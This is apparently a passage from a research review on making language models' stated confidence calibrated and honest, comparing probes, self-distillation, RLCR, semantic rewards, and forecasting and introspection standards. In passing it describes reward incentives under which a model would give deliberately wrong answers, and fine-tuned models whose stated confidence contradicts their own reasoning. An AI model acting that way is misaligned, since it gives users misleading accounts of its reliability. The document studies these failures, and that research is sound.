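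The Gemma experiments also make a simple failure of readout less likely. The hidden state at the line break predicts the written rating well, and swapping it changes the rating in the expected direction. The rating seems to reflect an internal evaluation, but that evaluation differs from the estimate a probe gives after training on graded answers. Some of what such probes detect may not be the model's own estimate. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, at the earliest layer where the probe for disagreement worked, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions.

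Another result suggests that models can express useful internal information when asked a different question, which counts against a general barrier between internal signals and words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate several things besides confidence, including the effort a task had taken and their ability to do it. The best of these ratings, usually effort or ability, predicted failure better than confidence did, by 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC on average. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is, and effort ratings may partly reflect the type of task. But effort ratings remained informative after the researchers controlled for text length and outside ratings of difficulty.

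A different explanation is that training rewards confident answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research that found the reward models used for reinforcement learning are biased towards confident responses, whether right or wrong. Measurements of stated confidence fit this account. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, the average expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave average confidence ratings of 19% to 52% as a base model and 88% after instruction tuning. Mistral's ratings, however, were no higher after tuning than the highest averages for its base version.

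Reward training cannot be the whole cause, because base models have the problem too. The base models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had well-calibrated token probabilities on MMLU, but the percentages they stated had an average ECE of 0.39, which rose to 0.61 after instruction tuning and with the chat template. These figures cover all four options, so high confidence in wrong options counts heavily. Pretraining directly improves the probabilities a model assigns to answers but does much less for the percentages it writes. The training text contains people's confidence in their own answers, which is a poor guide to how often the model is right.

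The gap may also arise because the signals measure different things. The spread describes which answers a model would give, a correctness probe estimates how often such answers are right, and the stated figure is an assessment of one answer the model has already given. A model could give a different year on each of two runs and rate both as plausible when assessing them separately. This would explain why stated confidence correlates only weakly with spread, and why the confidences stated for competing answers can total well over 100%, even if no information is lost.

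The difference in what the signals measure does not excuse the errors in stated confidence. A judgement of a finished answer is still a probability that the answer is right, and the user will take it as one. In the treaty example, the difference explains why the stated figure isn't 70%, but not why the model states 95% confidence in each of three different years. The model's bias towards its own answers and the effects of reward training better explain that, and developers may be able to reduce both by changing how they train the model to state its confidence.

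## Methods for turning internal uncertainty into a statement

Steering a model's stated confidence towards a probe's estimate requires access to the model's hidden states every time someone asks a question. Other methods train the model to state its uncertainty by itself. Some train it to describe the whole distribution over outcomes, and others to give a single number. The training signal may come from inside the model or from an answer key, which affects what a user can learn about the model from its statement.

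### Describing the whole distribution

A single percentage leaves out most of the outcome distribution. In the treaty example, a complete statement would be something like "Most likely 1887, possibly 1889, with a small chance of 1878". To test whether models can write such statements, researchers need a way to compare a statement with a distribution.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, the latest version of the Apple study mentioned earlier, base the comparison on prediction. A summary is ideal if it tells a reader as much about the model's next answer as a large sample of its answers would:

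*I*(*A*; *B*) = *I*(*S*; *B*).

Here *A* is the set of sampled answers, *S* is the summary, *B* is a new answer from the same model, and *I* is mutual information. Nobody can easily calculate mutual information between texts, so the researchers use a fill-in-the-blank test instead. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when it is as useful as the samples for filling every blank. The test works as follows:

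1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and have the model write its summary.
2. Draw a new answer and hide one word of it.
3. Show a second language model, the judge, the summary and the incomplete answer, and record the probabilities it gives to possible missing words.
4. Do the same with the 50 answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The final score, where lower is better, averages this distance over 1,000 questions, 50 new answers to each question, and all the words in those answers except very common ones.

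Suppose the hidden word is the year in "The treaty came into force in 1887". After reading the 50 answers, an ideal judge would assign probabilities of 70% to 1887, 20% to 1889 and 10% to 1878. After reading only "It was 1887", it would assign nearly all the probability to 1887. After reading "It was 1887, 1889 or 1878", it might assign a third to each year. Both summaries score worse than one that gives the right proportions, as does one that adds a year the model would never have given.

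The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave almost the same results as one ten times larger. A judge that can fill the gap correctly without relying on the summary would make a poor summary look better than it is, so the prompt includes an instruction to use only the text above the gap. In tests on summaries of known quality, the score separated good summaries from almost-good ones and agreed with human judgements better than the alternatives, including having a language model rate each summary.

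None of the 20 models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested could faithfully summarize its own distribution over possible answers unaided. Explicit instructions, reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and DPO did not change this. The models could write text that looked like a summary, but it listed arbitrary possibilities rather than the answers they would have given. They succeeded once the prompt included sampled answers.

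This last method needs no training, but it takes a lot of computation. With 50 samples, one reply requires 51 runs of the model, and the last run must process all 50 samples. The summary is also only as well calibrated as the spread it describes, so it cannot reveal self-consistent errors.

Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found reasoning more helpful. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and rated its confidence afterwards. Forcing it to write a long chain of thought before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its distribution, much as repeated sampling does. This would be compatible with the Apple results if the reasoning mentions several candidate answers, because the model can then use them like samples in a prompt. A single confidence score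 is also easier to get right than a list of alternatives with their proportions.

### Copying a probe's estimate into the stated number

Xi and colleagues used the correctness probe described earlier to make training data. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation, has four steps:

1. A reasoning model answers each training question 20 times, stating its confidence each time.
2. The probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
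3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, both at the end of the reply and wherever the reasoning mentions it. Another language model rejects replies whose wording no longer fits the number.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies.

In one reply, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The correct answer was Glasgow. The program changed 85 to 66 but left the wrong answer in place, because it is meant to adjust only the model's stated confidence.

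The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the researchers tested the result on three other sets of factual questions. They also tried two rival labels: the share of samples that gave the same answer, which measures the spread, and the share of samples that were right. These were the average calibration errors (ECE) on the three unfamiliar sets:

| Source of the stated number | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
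|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| Trained on share of matching samples | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| Trained on share of correct samples | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Trained on the probe's estimate for each reply | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| Trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.099 | 0.089 |

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on replies that kept the original numbers. This version's error was 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers, not the extra training.

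Murphy's decomposition shows why the probe was a promising teacher. For the original Qwen model, the parts were:

| Questions | Stated: penalty | Stated: resolution | Probe: penalty | Probe: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.116 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

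The decomposition does not cover the trained model, but that model's Brier scores set a lower limit on its resolution. The reliability penalty can't be negative, so resolution must be at least the uncertainty term minus the Brier score. For the version trained on question averages, that gives about 0.099 on TriviaQA, 0.082 on EntityQuestions and 0.052 on NQ-open, all well above the original model's figures. Training therefore added information to the stated number, which rescaling cannot do. The limit shows no such gain on SimpleQA, where the trained model's Brier score of 0.101 is worse than the 0.071 it would get by always stating 8%, roughly the share of those questions it answers correctly.

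Surprisingly, the share of correct samples was a more accurate label than the probe's estimate. With ten samples, it was typically within 8 percentage points of Qwen's true accuracy on a training question, compared with 19 for the probe. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden state contains. If nothing in the hidden state distinguishes a question the model always gets wrong, the model can only memorize its low label, which doesn't help with new questions. Consistent with this, on training questions the original model almost never got right, models that learned from the share of correct samples were off from their own labels by 27 points, compared with 14 points for models that learned from the probe.

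The poor result for spread labels may come from the way replies were grouped into answers. On 134 of 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, the probe's estimate was far above the answer's share of the samples. Replies to these questions were right 77% of the time, but the average share was only about 39%. If the grouping rule had counted all correct replies to a question as one answer, each correct reply would have had a share of *a*, where *a* is the fraction of replies that were correct. The average share would then have been at least 0.77², or 59%. The rule therefore probably split correct replies among several answers because they were worded differently. The training labels may well have had the same fault, in which case the experiment shows little about how well a correct measurement of the spread would work.

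The trained model also kept some of the original's faults. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to 229% on average before training and 138% after, although they should not exceed 100%. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, both the probe and the models that learned from it stayed confident when the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options.

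### Predicting a later estimate from an earlier state

A probe that reads the hidden state after an answer is usually more accurate than one that reads it before, but it can't give an estimate until the model has answered. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tries to get some of the later probe's accuracy from the earlier state. Kale trains the later probe on graded answers, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's estimates using only the hidden state from before the answer.

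The average AUROC over five open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters was:

| Questions | Probe before answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closed 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which may be averages of the percentages calculated for each model.

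Distillation cannot add information that the earlier state lacks. If the later probe gave each answer its true chance of being right, then among questions that look identical before the answer, the average of those chances would equal the average of the grades. With unlimited data, training on either label would therefore give the same result. The later probe's estimates help because they are less noisy than grades. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets a grade of 0 or 1, but an estimate near 0.7.

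Training on 25 examples was enough for the distilled predictor to beat an ordinary probe trained on the same number, but the predictor indirectly benefited from many more than 25 grades. The later probe that supplied its 25 estimates had learned from the full training set of graded answers.

The predictor worked on other datasets of the same kind but did much worse on different kinds, such as when moved from factual questions to mathematics. Waiting for the answer and rating it takes 2.2 to 2.5 times the resources of making an estimate beforehand, so the method could help a system decide whether to look something up before answering. The estimate comes from a separate predictor, like a probe's estimate displayed beside an answer, so the method doesn't change what the model itself states.

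### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train a small model to state how consistently it would answer. The researcher pre-registered the study, publishing the plan and the criteria for success before the experiment began. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, the researcher sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, counted the correct ones and converted the count into a confidence from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The researcher then trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

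The plan was to train only on questions for which the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This filter ruined the experiment. Gemma had been right all ten times on 963 questions, wrong all ten times on 729, and sometimes right on the other 308. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 with a target of 5%, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. A model can do very well on this data by writing "95%" every time. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the criteria set in advance, the project should have stopped.

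The researcher then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* labels this part exploratory, because the plan had not included it. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model that learned from shuffled targets stayed at chance. But nearly every rating was 5% or 95%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22% |
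| 95% | 498 | 77% |

The ratings are informative but too extreme. Their resolution is about 0.075, and their reliability penalty, which recalibration would remove, is about 0.031. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states had an AUROC of up to 0.837, so the ratings still left out some of the information a probe could extract.

The study's targets are based on how many of the model's ten sampled answers are correct, which requires an answer key. They therefore measure accuracy, although the study's title and its description of the targets suggest that the model learned to report its own agreement. If all ten samples give the same wrong year, agreement is perfect but the target is 5%. The ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 because a count of correct answers almost perfectly predicts whether the model's next answer to the same question will be correct. That makes it a poor benchmark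 for what agreement alone could achieve. The rescue shows that a small model can learn to sort its answers into likely right and likely wrong, but not that it reports its spread.

### Rewarding the stated number by outcome

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the stated confidence together. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model reasons, answers and states a confidence *c*. As Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, write it, the reward is

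*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the formula given earlier for the expected Brier score makes the expected reward

*q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The best confidence is therefore *c* = *q*, which gives a reward of *q*². Since *q*² rises with *q*, the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

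Not every proper scoring rule would preserve that incentive. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

Nothing in the RLCR reward mentions the model's spread, and the reward can even remove it. Suppose that the three years in the treaty example really have chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right. A model that samples them in those proportions and states the correct chance each time has an expected reward of

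0.7 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.35.

A model that always answers 1887 with 70% confidence gets a reward of 0.49. Training long enough on this reward would therefore produce a model that gives 1887 with 70% confidence in all 50 conversations. Its confidence would be calibrated and useful, but it would not describe the model's spread, because there would be none. The 70% also doesn't depend on the spread before training, since the reward would still favour 70% if the model had originally given 1887 in 95% of samples.

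Real training falls short of this ideal, but the results show a similar separation. Yu and colleagues studied a Llama model trained with RLCR in their work on semantic-level rewards. Replies that gave the same answer to the same question stated very different confidences, which did not track how many samples agreed.

A related method, ConfTuner, fine-tunes only the final number, using a Brier-style loss. When Xi and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-14B, it ranked answers to unfamiliar factual questions better than self-distillation did (AUROC 0.815 against 0.785). But in about 22% of its replies, the reasoning also included a confidence figure, and in 28% of those the final number differed from that figure by more than 20 points. Typically, the reasoning ended with a confidence of about 60% and the model then stated 20%. For self-distillation, which edits both numbers together, the corresponding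 share was 0.1%. Fine-tuning only the final number can therefore make it more accurate while leaving it in conflict with the reasoning the user reads.

RLCR's calibration also weakens on new tasks. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and reported an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on the much harder SimpleQA. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, with little tuning, and could not get it to work. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, although accuracy was only 69% to 81%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model sometimes writes, so it has few chances to reward low numbers if the model hardly ever writes them. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model low numbers directly.

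In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed DCPO, another reinforcement learning method, which separates the training of the answer from the training of the confidence. According to Xu and colleagues, both this paper and the RLCR paper reported that stated confidence did better than a separately trained estimator. Xu and colleagues dispute this. They trained a copy of the whole language model to estimate confidence from finished replies and found that it got worse if training went on too long, with its Brier score on unfamiliar tasks rising from 0.184 to 0.258. With less training, the estimator beat RLCR's stated confidence by 0.161 in AUROC on familiar tasks and 0.078 on unfamiliar ones. The earlier comparisons may therefore have used overtrained estimators.

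### Rewarding a better spread

The semantic reward that Yu and colleagues designed, mentioned earlier, trains the spread itself, and their model never writes a confidence. During training, it answers each question eight times. Each answer earns a reward for being correct plus a weighted reward for how it compares with the other seven:

- a correct answer earns the share of the others that agree with it;
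- a wrong answer earns the share of the others that disagree with it.

Suppose five answers are correct and the other three all give the same wrong year. Each correct answer scores 0.57 on this part because it agrees with four of the other seven, and each wrong one scores 0.71 because it disagrees with five. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have scored 1.

The researchers compared their entropy-based confidence before and after training on HotpotQA, and also with the number stated by a model trained with RLCR. The averages over four datasets were:

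| Model | Spread before: ECE | AUROC | RLCR, stated: ECE | AUROC | Spread after: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.743 | 0.184 | 0.675 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

RLCR's stated number was better calibrated than the original spread in all three models but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The semantic reward improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

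On hard questions, this reward can train the model away from correct answers that it rarely finds. The weight on the second part of the reward grows during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness. If one answer out of eight is then correct and the seven wrong ones all differ, the correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each wrong answer receives more than 1. This may be one reason why Llama answered 27% of HotpotQA questions correctly after this training, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. The other two models' accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower.

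### How the methods compare

| Method | Training signal | What the user gets | Runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of own samples | None | Possible answers with proportions | One per sample, plus one |
| Self-distillation | Estimate from a correctness probe | Stated number | One |
| Future Confidence Distillation | Estimate from a later probe | Separate number before the answer | Less than one |
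| Gemma 3 4B, without the filter | Correct answers out of ten | Stated number, nearly always 5% or 95% | One |
| RLCR | Outcome | Stated number | One |
| Semantic reward | Outcome and agreement | Number calculated from samples | Several |

The published scores come from different models and questions, so they don't show which method is most accurate. Among methods that have the model write its uncertainty as a number, self-distillation has the strongest evidence. It improved calibration and ranking on unfamiliar factual questions in two model families, and beat several alternatives trained on the same data. Its training is also simpler than reinforcement learning, although it requires building a probe for each model first. The semantic reward gave similar calibration, but the user has to generate several samples each time.

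No method has been convincingly shown to be calibrated across very different tasks. Kale's predictors did poorly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for short-answer knowledge questions. On a mathematics benchmark, their trained model still ranked its answers well, but it was right 90% of the time, so the test was a weak check for overconfidence.

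The methods rank differently if the aim is a faithful report. Summarizing samples is the only method in the table that shows the user which answers the model might have given and how often, and the only one that needs no answer key. The others all learn from graded answers, directly or through a probe, so they estimate the chance that an answer is right. Yu and colleagues mention two methods, FUT and RLMF, that fall between these groups. Both train a model to match its stated confidence or hedging to the consistency of its samples, and both largely preserve its distribution of answers.

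### Whether training changes what the model reports

Any training that changes how a model states its confidence may also change the spread or hidden states it is supposed to report. In the Gemma experiment, for example, the targets described how often the original model answered correctly, but training lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. On some questions, the model was therefore learning to report a success rate it no longer had.

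In self-distillation, the confidence labels seem to have had little effect on the answers. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA was 74.9% with the probe's numbers and 74.7% with the original ones. Both exceed the original model's 72.9% because the researchers started again from the base version, which made the model slightly better at recalling facts. But similar accuracy does not mean that the answers to each question vary as much as before. When Xi and colleagues compared the trained model's statements with the probe's reading of the original model, the correlation across questions was 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on SimpleQA. This shows that the trained model learned from its teacher, but testing whether its statements match its own hidden states would require a new probe on that model.

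Xu and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after measurement of RLCR. They trained one estimator on replies from a model rewarded only for correctness and another on replies from a model trained with RLCR. The second estimator did worse on most measures, even though the RLCR model's replies included an explicit analysis of confidence. The researchers suggest that the added self-assessment may obscure useful signals in the reasoning. Both estimators were separate, fully fine-tuned models that read the finished text, so the result does not directly show how RLCR affected the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

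The semantic reward is the only method with a clear measurement of the spread before and after training, and training changed the spread a great deal, as intended. The researchers calculate the method's uncertainty number from the trained model's samples, so it describes that model's spread but provides little information about the model's uncertainty before training.

The other methods could be tested directly by sampling 50 answers to each question before and after training, fitting a new probe to the trained model, and comparing its statements with both sets of measurements. Questions on which the spread had changed would be the most informative. If the stated confidence followed the new spread on those questions, the model would have learned to report its current state, whereas if it followed the old spread, the model would have learned a fixed description of its state before training.

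## What would make such a statement honest

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy or to the spread of its sampled answers, but neither is enough to make the statement honest. Meteorologists recognized decades ago that a forecaster can publish a number that scores well without believing it.

### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality is how closely it matches what happens, and value is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. Only consistency is a matter of honesty, so an honest forecast can still be wrong. A forecaster who copies a colleague's forecast without believing it is dishonest even if the number is accurate.

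The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, gives examples where a forecast's quality differs from its value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but of little use. The group also accepts that forecasters may be justified in deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when failing to predict it would have serious consequences.

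Overforecasting may add value, but it sacrifices consistency, and it is usually unnecessary if the forecast is a probability. If diverting a flight costs 1 unit and meeting unexpected fog costs 20, the airline should divert whenever the chance of fog is above 5%, so an honest forecast of 10% is enough to justify diverting. A language model that states low confidence on every medical question so that people will see a doctor also sacrifices consistency for possible value.

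Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's link between proper scoring rules and honesty assumes that the forecaster already has a belief and wants a good score. But training a language model with a proper score can change the model's judgement along with its report. The model may then report well-calibrated numbers, but the score alone cannot show that those numbers express a judgement.

### A faithful 90% and a calibrated 60%

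Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 90% of samples on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 60 of them. If the model attaches "90%" to these answers, it describes its own distribution faithfully, but it is badly miscalibrated. Its Brier score is

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

If a developer's software replaces each 90% with 60%, the score improves to 0.24. The replacement also helps users. Someone who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one should act only if the chance of being right is above 75%. This person would act on all 100 answers if told 90%, for a net loss of 120 − 60 = 60, but would act on none if told 60% and lose nothing.

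The 60% is therefore better in quality and value. It may still fail Murphy's test of consistency, because the developer took it from a record of past answers and made the correction without using the model. It is an honest statement by the developer about the model.

One could reply that people who correct for their own record are being honest. A forecaster may feel 90% sure but know that only 60% of her 90% forecasts come true. The working group defines consistency as a match between the forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, given what she knows. Her record is part of what she knows, so her best judgement is 60%, and publishing 90% would be less honest.

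Whether this reply applies to a language model depends on how much of the model's behaviour the correction changes. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model to write 60% itself. If the model has learned only to write that number, it will otherwise still behave as if it were 90% sure. It will answer from memory when told to look up anything it is less than 75% sure of, and it will say 10% when asked for the chance that some other answer is right.

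If the model now looks the answer up and gives the alternatives 40%, it is using the corrected figure as a judgement. It is then reasonable to call the figure the model's own, even though it came from training, just as the forecaster's 60% is her own even though it came from a table of past results. The self-distilled Qwen model described earlier partly met this standard, since its confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to much less than before training, though still to more than 100%.

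A model could also avoid the conflict by giving both numbers: "I give this answer nine times in ten, but when I'm this consistent I'm right about six times in ten." Anyone can check the first number by sampling the model repeatedly and the second by comparing its answers with an answer key.

### Where the spread comes from

Calling a statement of 90% confidence faithful assumes that the share of samples giving an answer is evidence of what the model believes. But answers can vary for reasons that have little to do with doubt about a fact.

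The question may be ambiguous. A treaty might have come into force in 1887 for its first parties and in 1889 for a country that joined later. A model that has both dates right could still answer 1887 half the time and 1889 the other half, because the question doesn't specify the country. A model guessing between the two years could produce the same split. The first model should ask what the user means, and the second should look the date up, but the split doesn't show which response is appropriate.

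Researchers can separate the two by asking again with each meaning spelled out. If the original answers are a mixture of the answers to the clarified questions, their entropy divides exactly:

*H*(answer) = *I*(answer; meaning) + *H*(answer | meaning).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that clarification removes, and the second is what remains. For an even split between two years, the total is 0.69. If each clarified question always gets a single year, all 0.69 comes from ambiguity. If each still gets an even split, it all comes from ignorance. If each gets its correct year 90% of the time, clarification removes 0.37 and leaves 0.33. The method requires a list of the possible meanings and clarified wording that does not give away the answer.

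Variety among human authors is another source of spread. A base model learns to predict text by many people. If 70% of the texts that mention the treaty date it to 1887 and 30% to 1889, a 70–30 split predicts well what the next author will write. This split resembles a poll of authors, which can be good evidence about the date, but "70% of writers say 1887" is a different claim from "I'm 70% sure it was 1887".

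Sampling settings also affect how often each answer appears. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss temperature and top-*p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches *p*. Suppose the three treaty years are single tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. With *p* set at 0.8, only the first two are kept, their probabilities rise to about 78% and 22%, and the third can never appear. With *p* at 0.5, the model always answers 1887. Keeling and Street suggest setting both temperature and *p* to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They add that even then, nobody has explained why the distribution of answers should reveal how confident the model is.

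### Whether the spread is a belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street use the term for a mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it literally. As evidence, they cite the warning by Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, which would be harmless if researchers only wanted useful numbers.

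They find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current methods could measure such credences. For example, a researcher might treat the probability of the token "Yes" as the model's credence in a statement. But "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so their probabilities should count too. And if "Yes" has a probability of 70% and the hedge "probably" has 12%, it is unclear how to combine the two. Rewording the question can change all these figures.

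Their objection to stated confidence is weaker. They say that whether a model reports its credence correctly is partly a matter of chance, because the software samples the figure at random. That is a reason to ask several times and look at the typical figure, as they suggest. The objection hardly applies to a model that writes 95% every time.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in hidden states instead. They note that researchers can uncover people's credences by offering them bets, whereas a language model cannot collect its winnings. They propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

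- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: it obeys the rules of logic or probability and does not change when the wording does.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Accuracy alone is too easy a standard to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested published probes that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had tracked a property that coincided with truth in the original data but was not truth itself. Other properties, such as being widely believed in the West, would also be hard to distinguish from truth using ordinary test questions.

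One way to test the spread against these standards is to compare the model's answers to different questions. Suppose its shares are 70% for 1887, 20% for 1889 and 10% for 1878. They add up to 100% by construction, so the total is no evidence of coherence. But if the model is coherent, it should also answer "yes" about 80% of the time when asked whether the treaty came into force before 1888, since 1887 and 1878 both qualify. If it says yes only half the time, the 70% describes how it answers one question, not a stable degree of belief about the treaty.

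The earlier evidence on uniformity is mixed. Probes for correctness often transfer between sets of factual questions, but they transfer poorly from factual questions to mathematics. Those probes were trained on graded answers, so a probe for spread might do better or worse.

The outcome distribution is also a fact about behaviour, and even a loaded die has one. On this account, an internal state that carries the spread counts as a belief only if it guides what the model does, which probes alone can't test.

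### Confidence that guides behaviour

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their confidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability of its chosen option. It answered 63.7% correctly. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time and answered 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly.

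Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. In a statistical model that included all the predictors, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside information. The researchers measured confidence before the model had the option to decline, so it can't be a by-product of that decision. Because the answers were single tokens, this confidence is also the share of samples that would give the chosen option, apart from a rescaling fitted to other questions. The result therefore applies directly to the spread over possible answers. Confidence still left most of the variation in declining unexplained.

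They also steered Gemma 3 27B between low and high confidence. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This doesn't settle whether the steering direction represents confidence, because the researchers built it by comparing trials where the model strongly preferred answering to declining with trials where the preference was slight. Adding such a direction should make the model answer more often in either case.

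The statistical analysis has a similar weakness. It attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, measured as the change in probability of the best answer relative to the option to decline. But the model declines when that option has the highest probability, so the measure nearly contains the result it is supposed to explain. A cleaner experiment would build the direction from the first round, where declining is impossible, and test whether steering along it changes how often the model declines in the second.

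The model's stated confidence also predicted whether it would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities. This held in all four models they tested, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at predicting which answers were right. So stated confidence has some connection with how a model behaves, which would be surprising if it were only a habit of phrasing.

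The researchers also looked for information about correctness in Gemma's hidden state just before the answer. They found none that helped to predict when the model would decline, beyond what the two measures of confidence already predicted. If the model had a better estimate of its accuracy but failed to write it down, its decisions to decline might have followed that estimate. They did not in this experiment, but the hidden state at that point contained little information about correctness (an AUROC of 0.59).

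Models don't take their confidence at face value either. In another test, the prompt told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold. According to the researchers' fitted rule, it was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was

1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, that threshold is about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would always answer in that case, and GPT-4o declined half the time. It may treat mistakes as more costly than the prompt implies, or the researchers' measure of confidence may differ from the one it uses.

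On short multiple-choice questions, then, a model's confidence arguably meets the standard of use. No one has yet shown the same for the spread over free-text answers or over the results of long reasoning.

### Must the report come from the state it describes?

A model that writes "70%" after every treaty date may match its internal spread on a particular question by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, rules this out by requiring "grounding", which means that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. The state must also influence the description internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify.

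Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard for introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection because anyone could read the thermometer. They therefore require that a model learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

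They tested this by having four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then classify their own sampling temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models were. Temperature is an unfavourable test, however, because it acts outside the network, which has no internal record of it.

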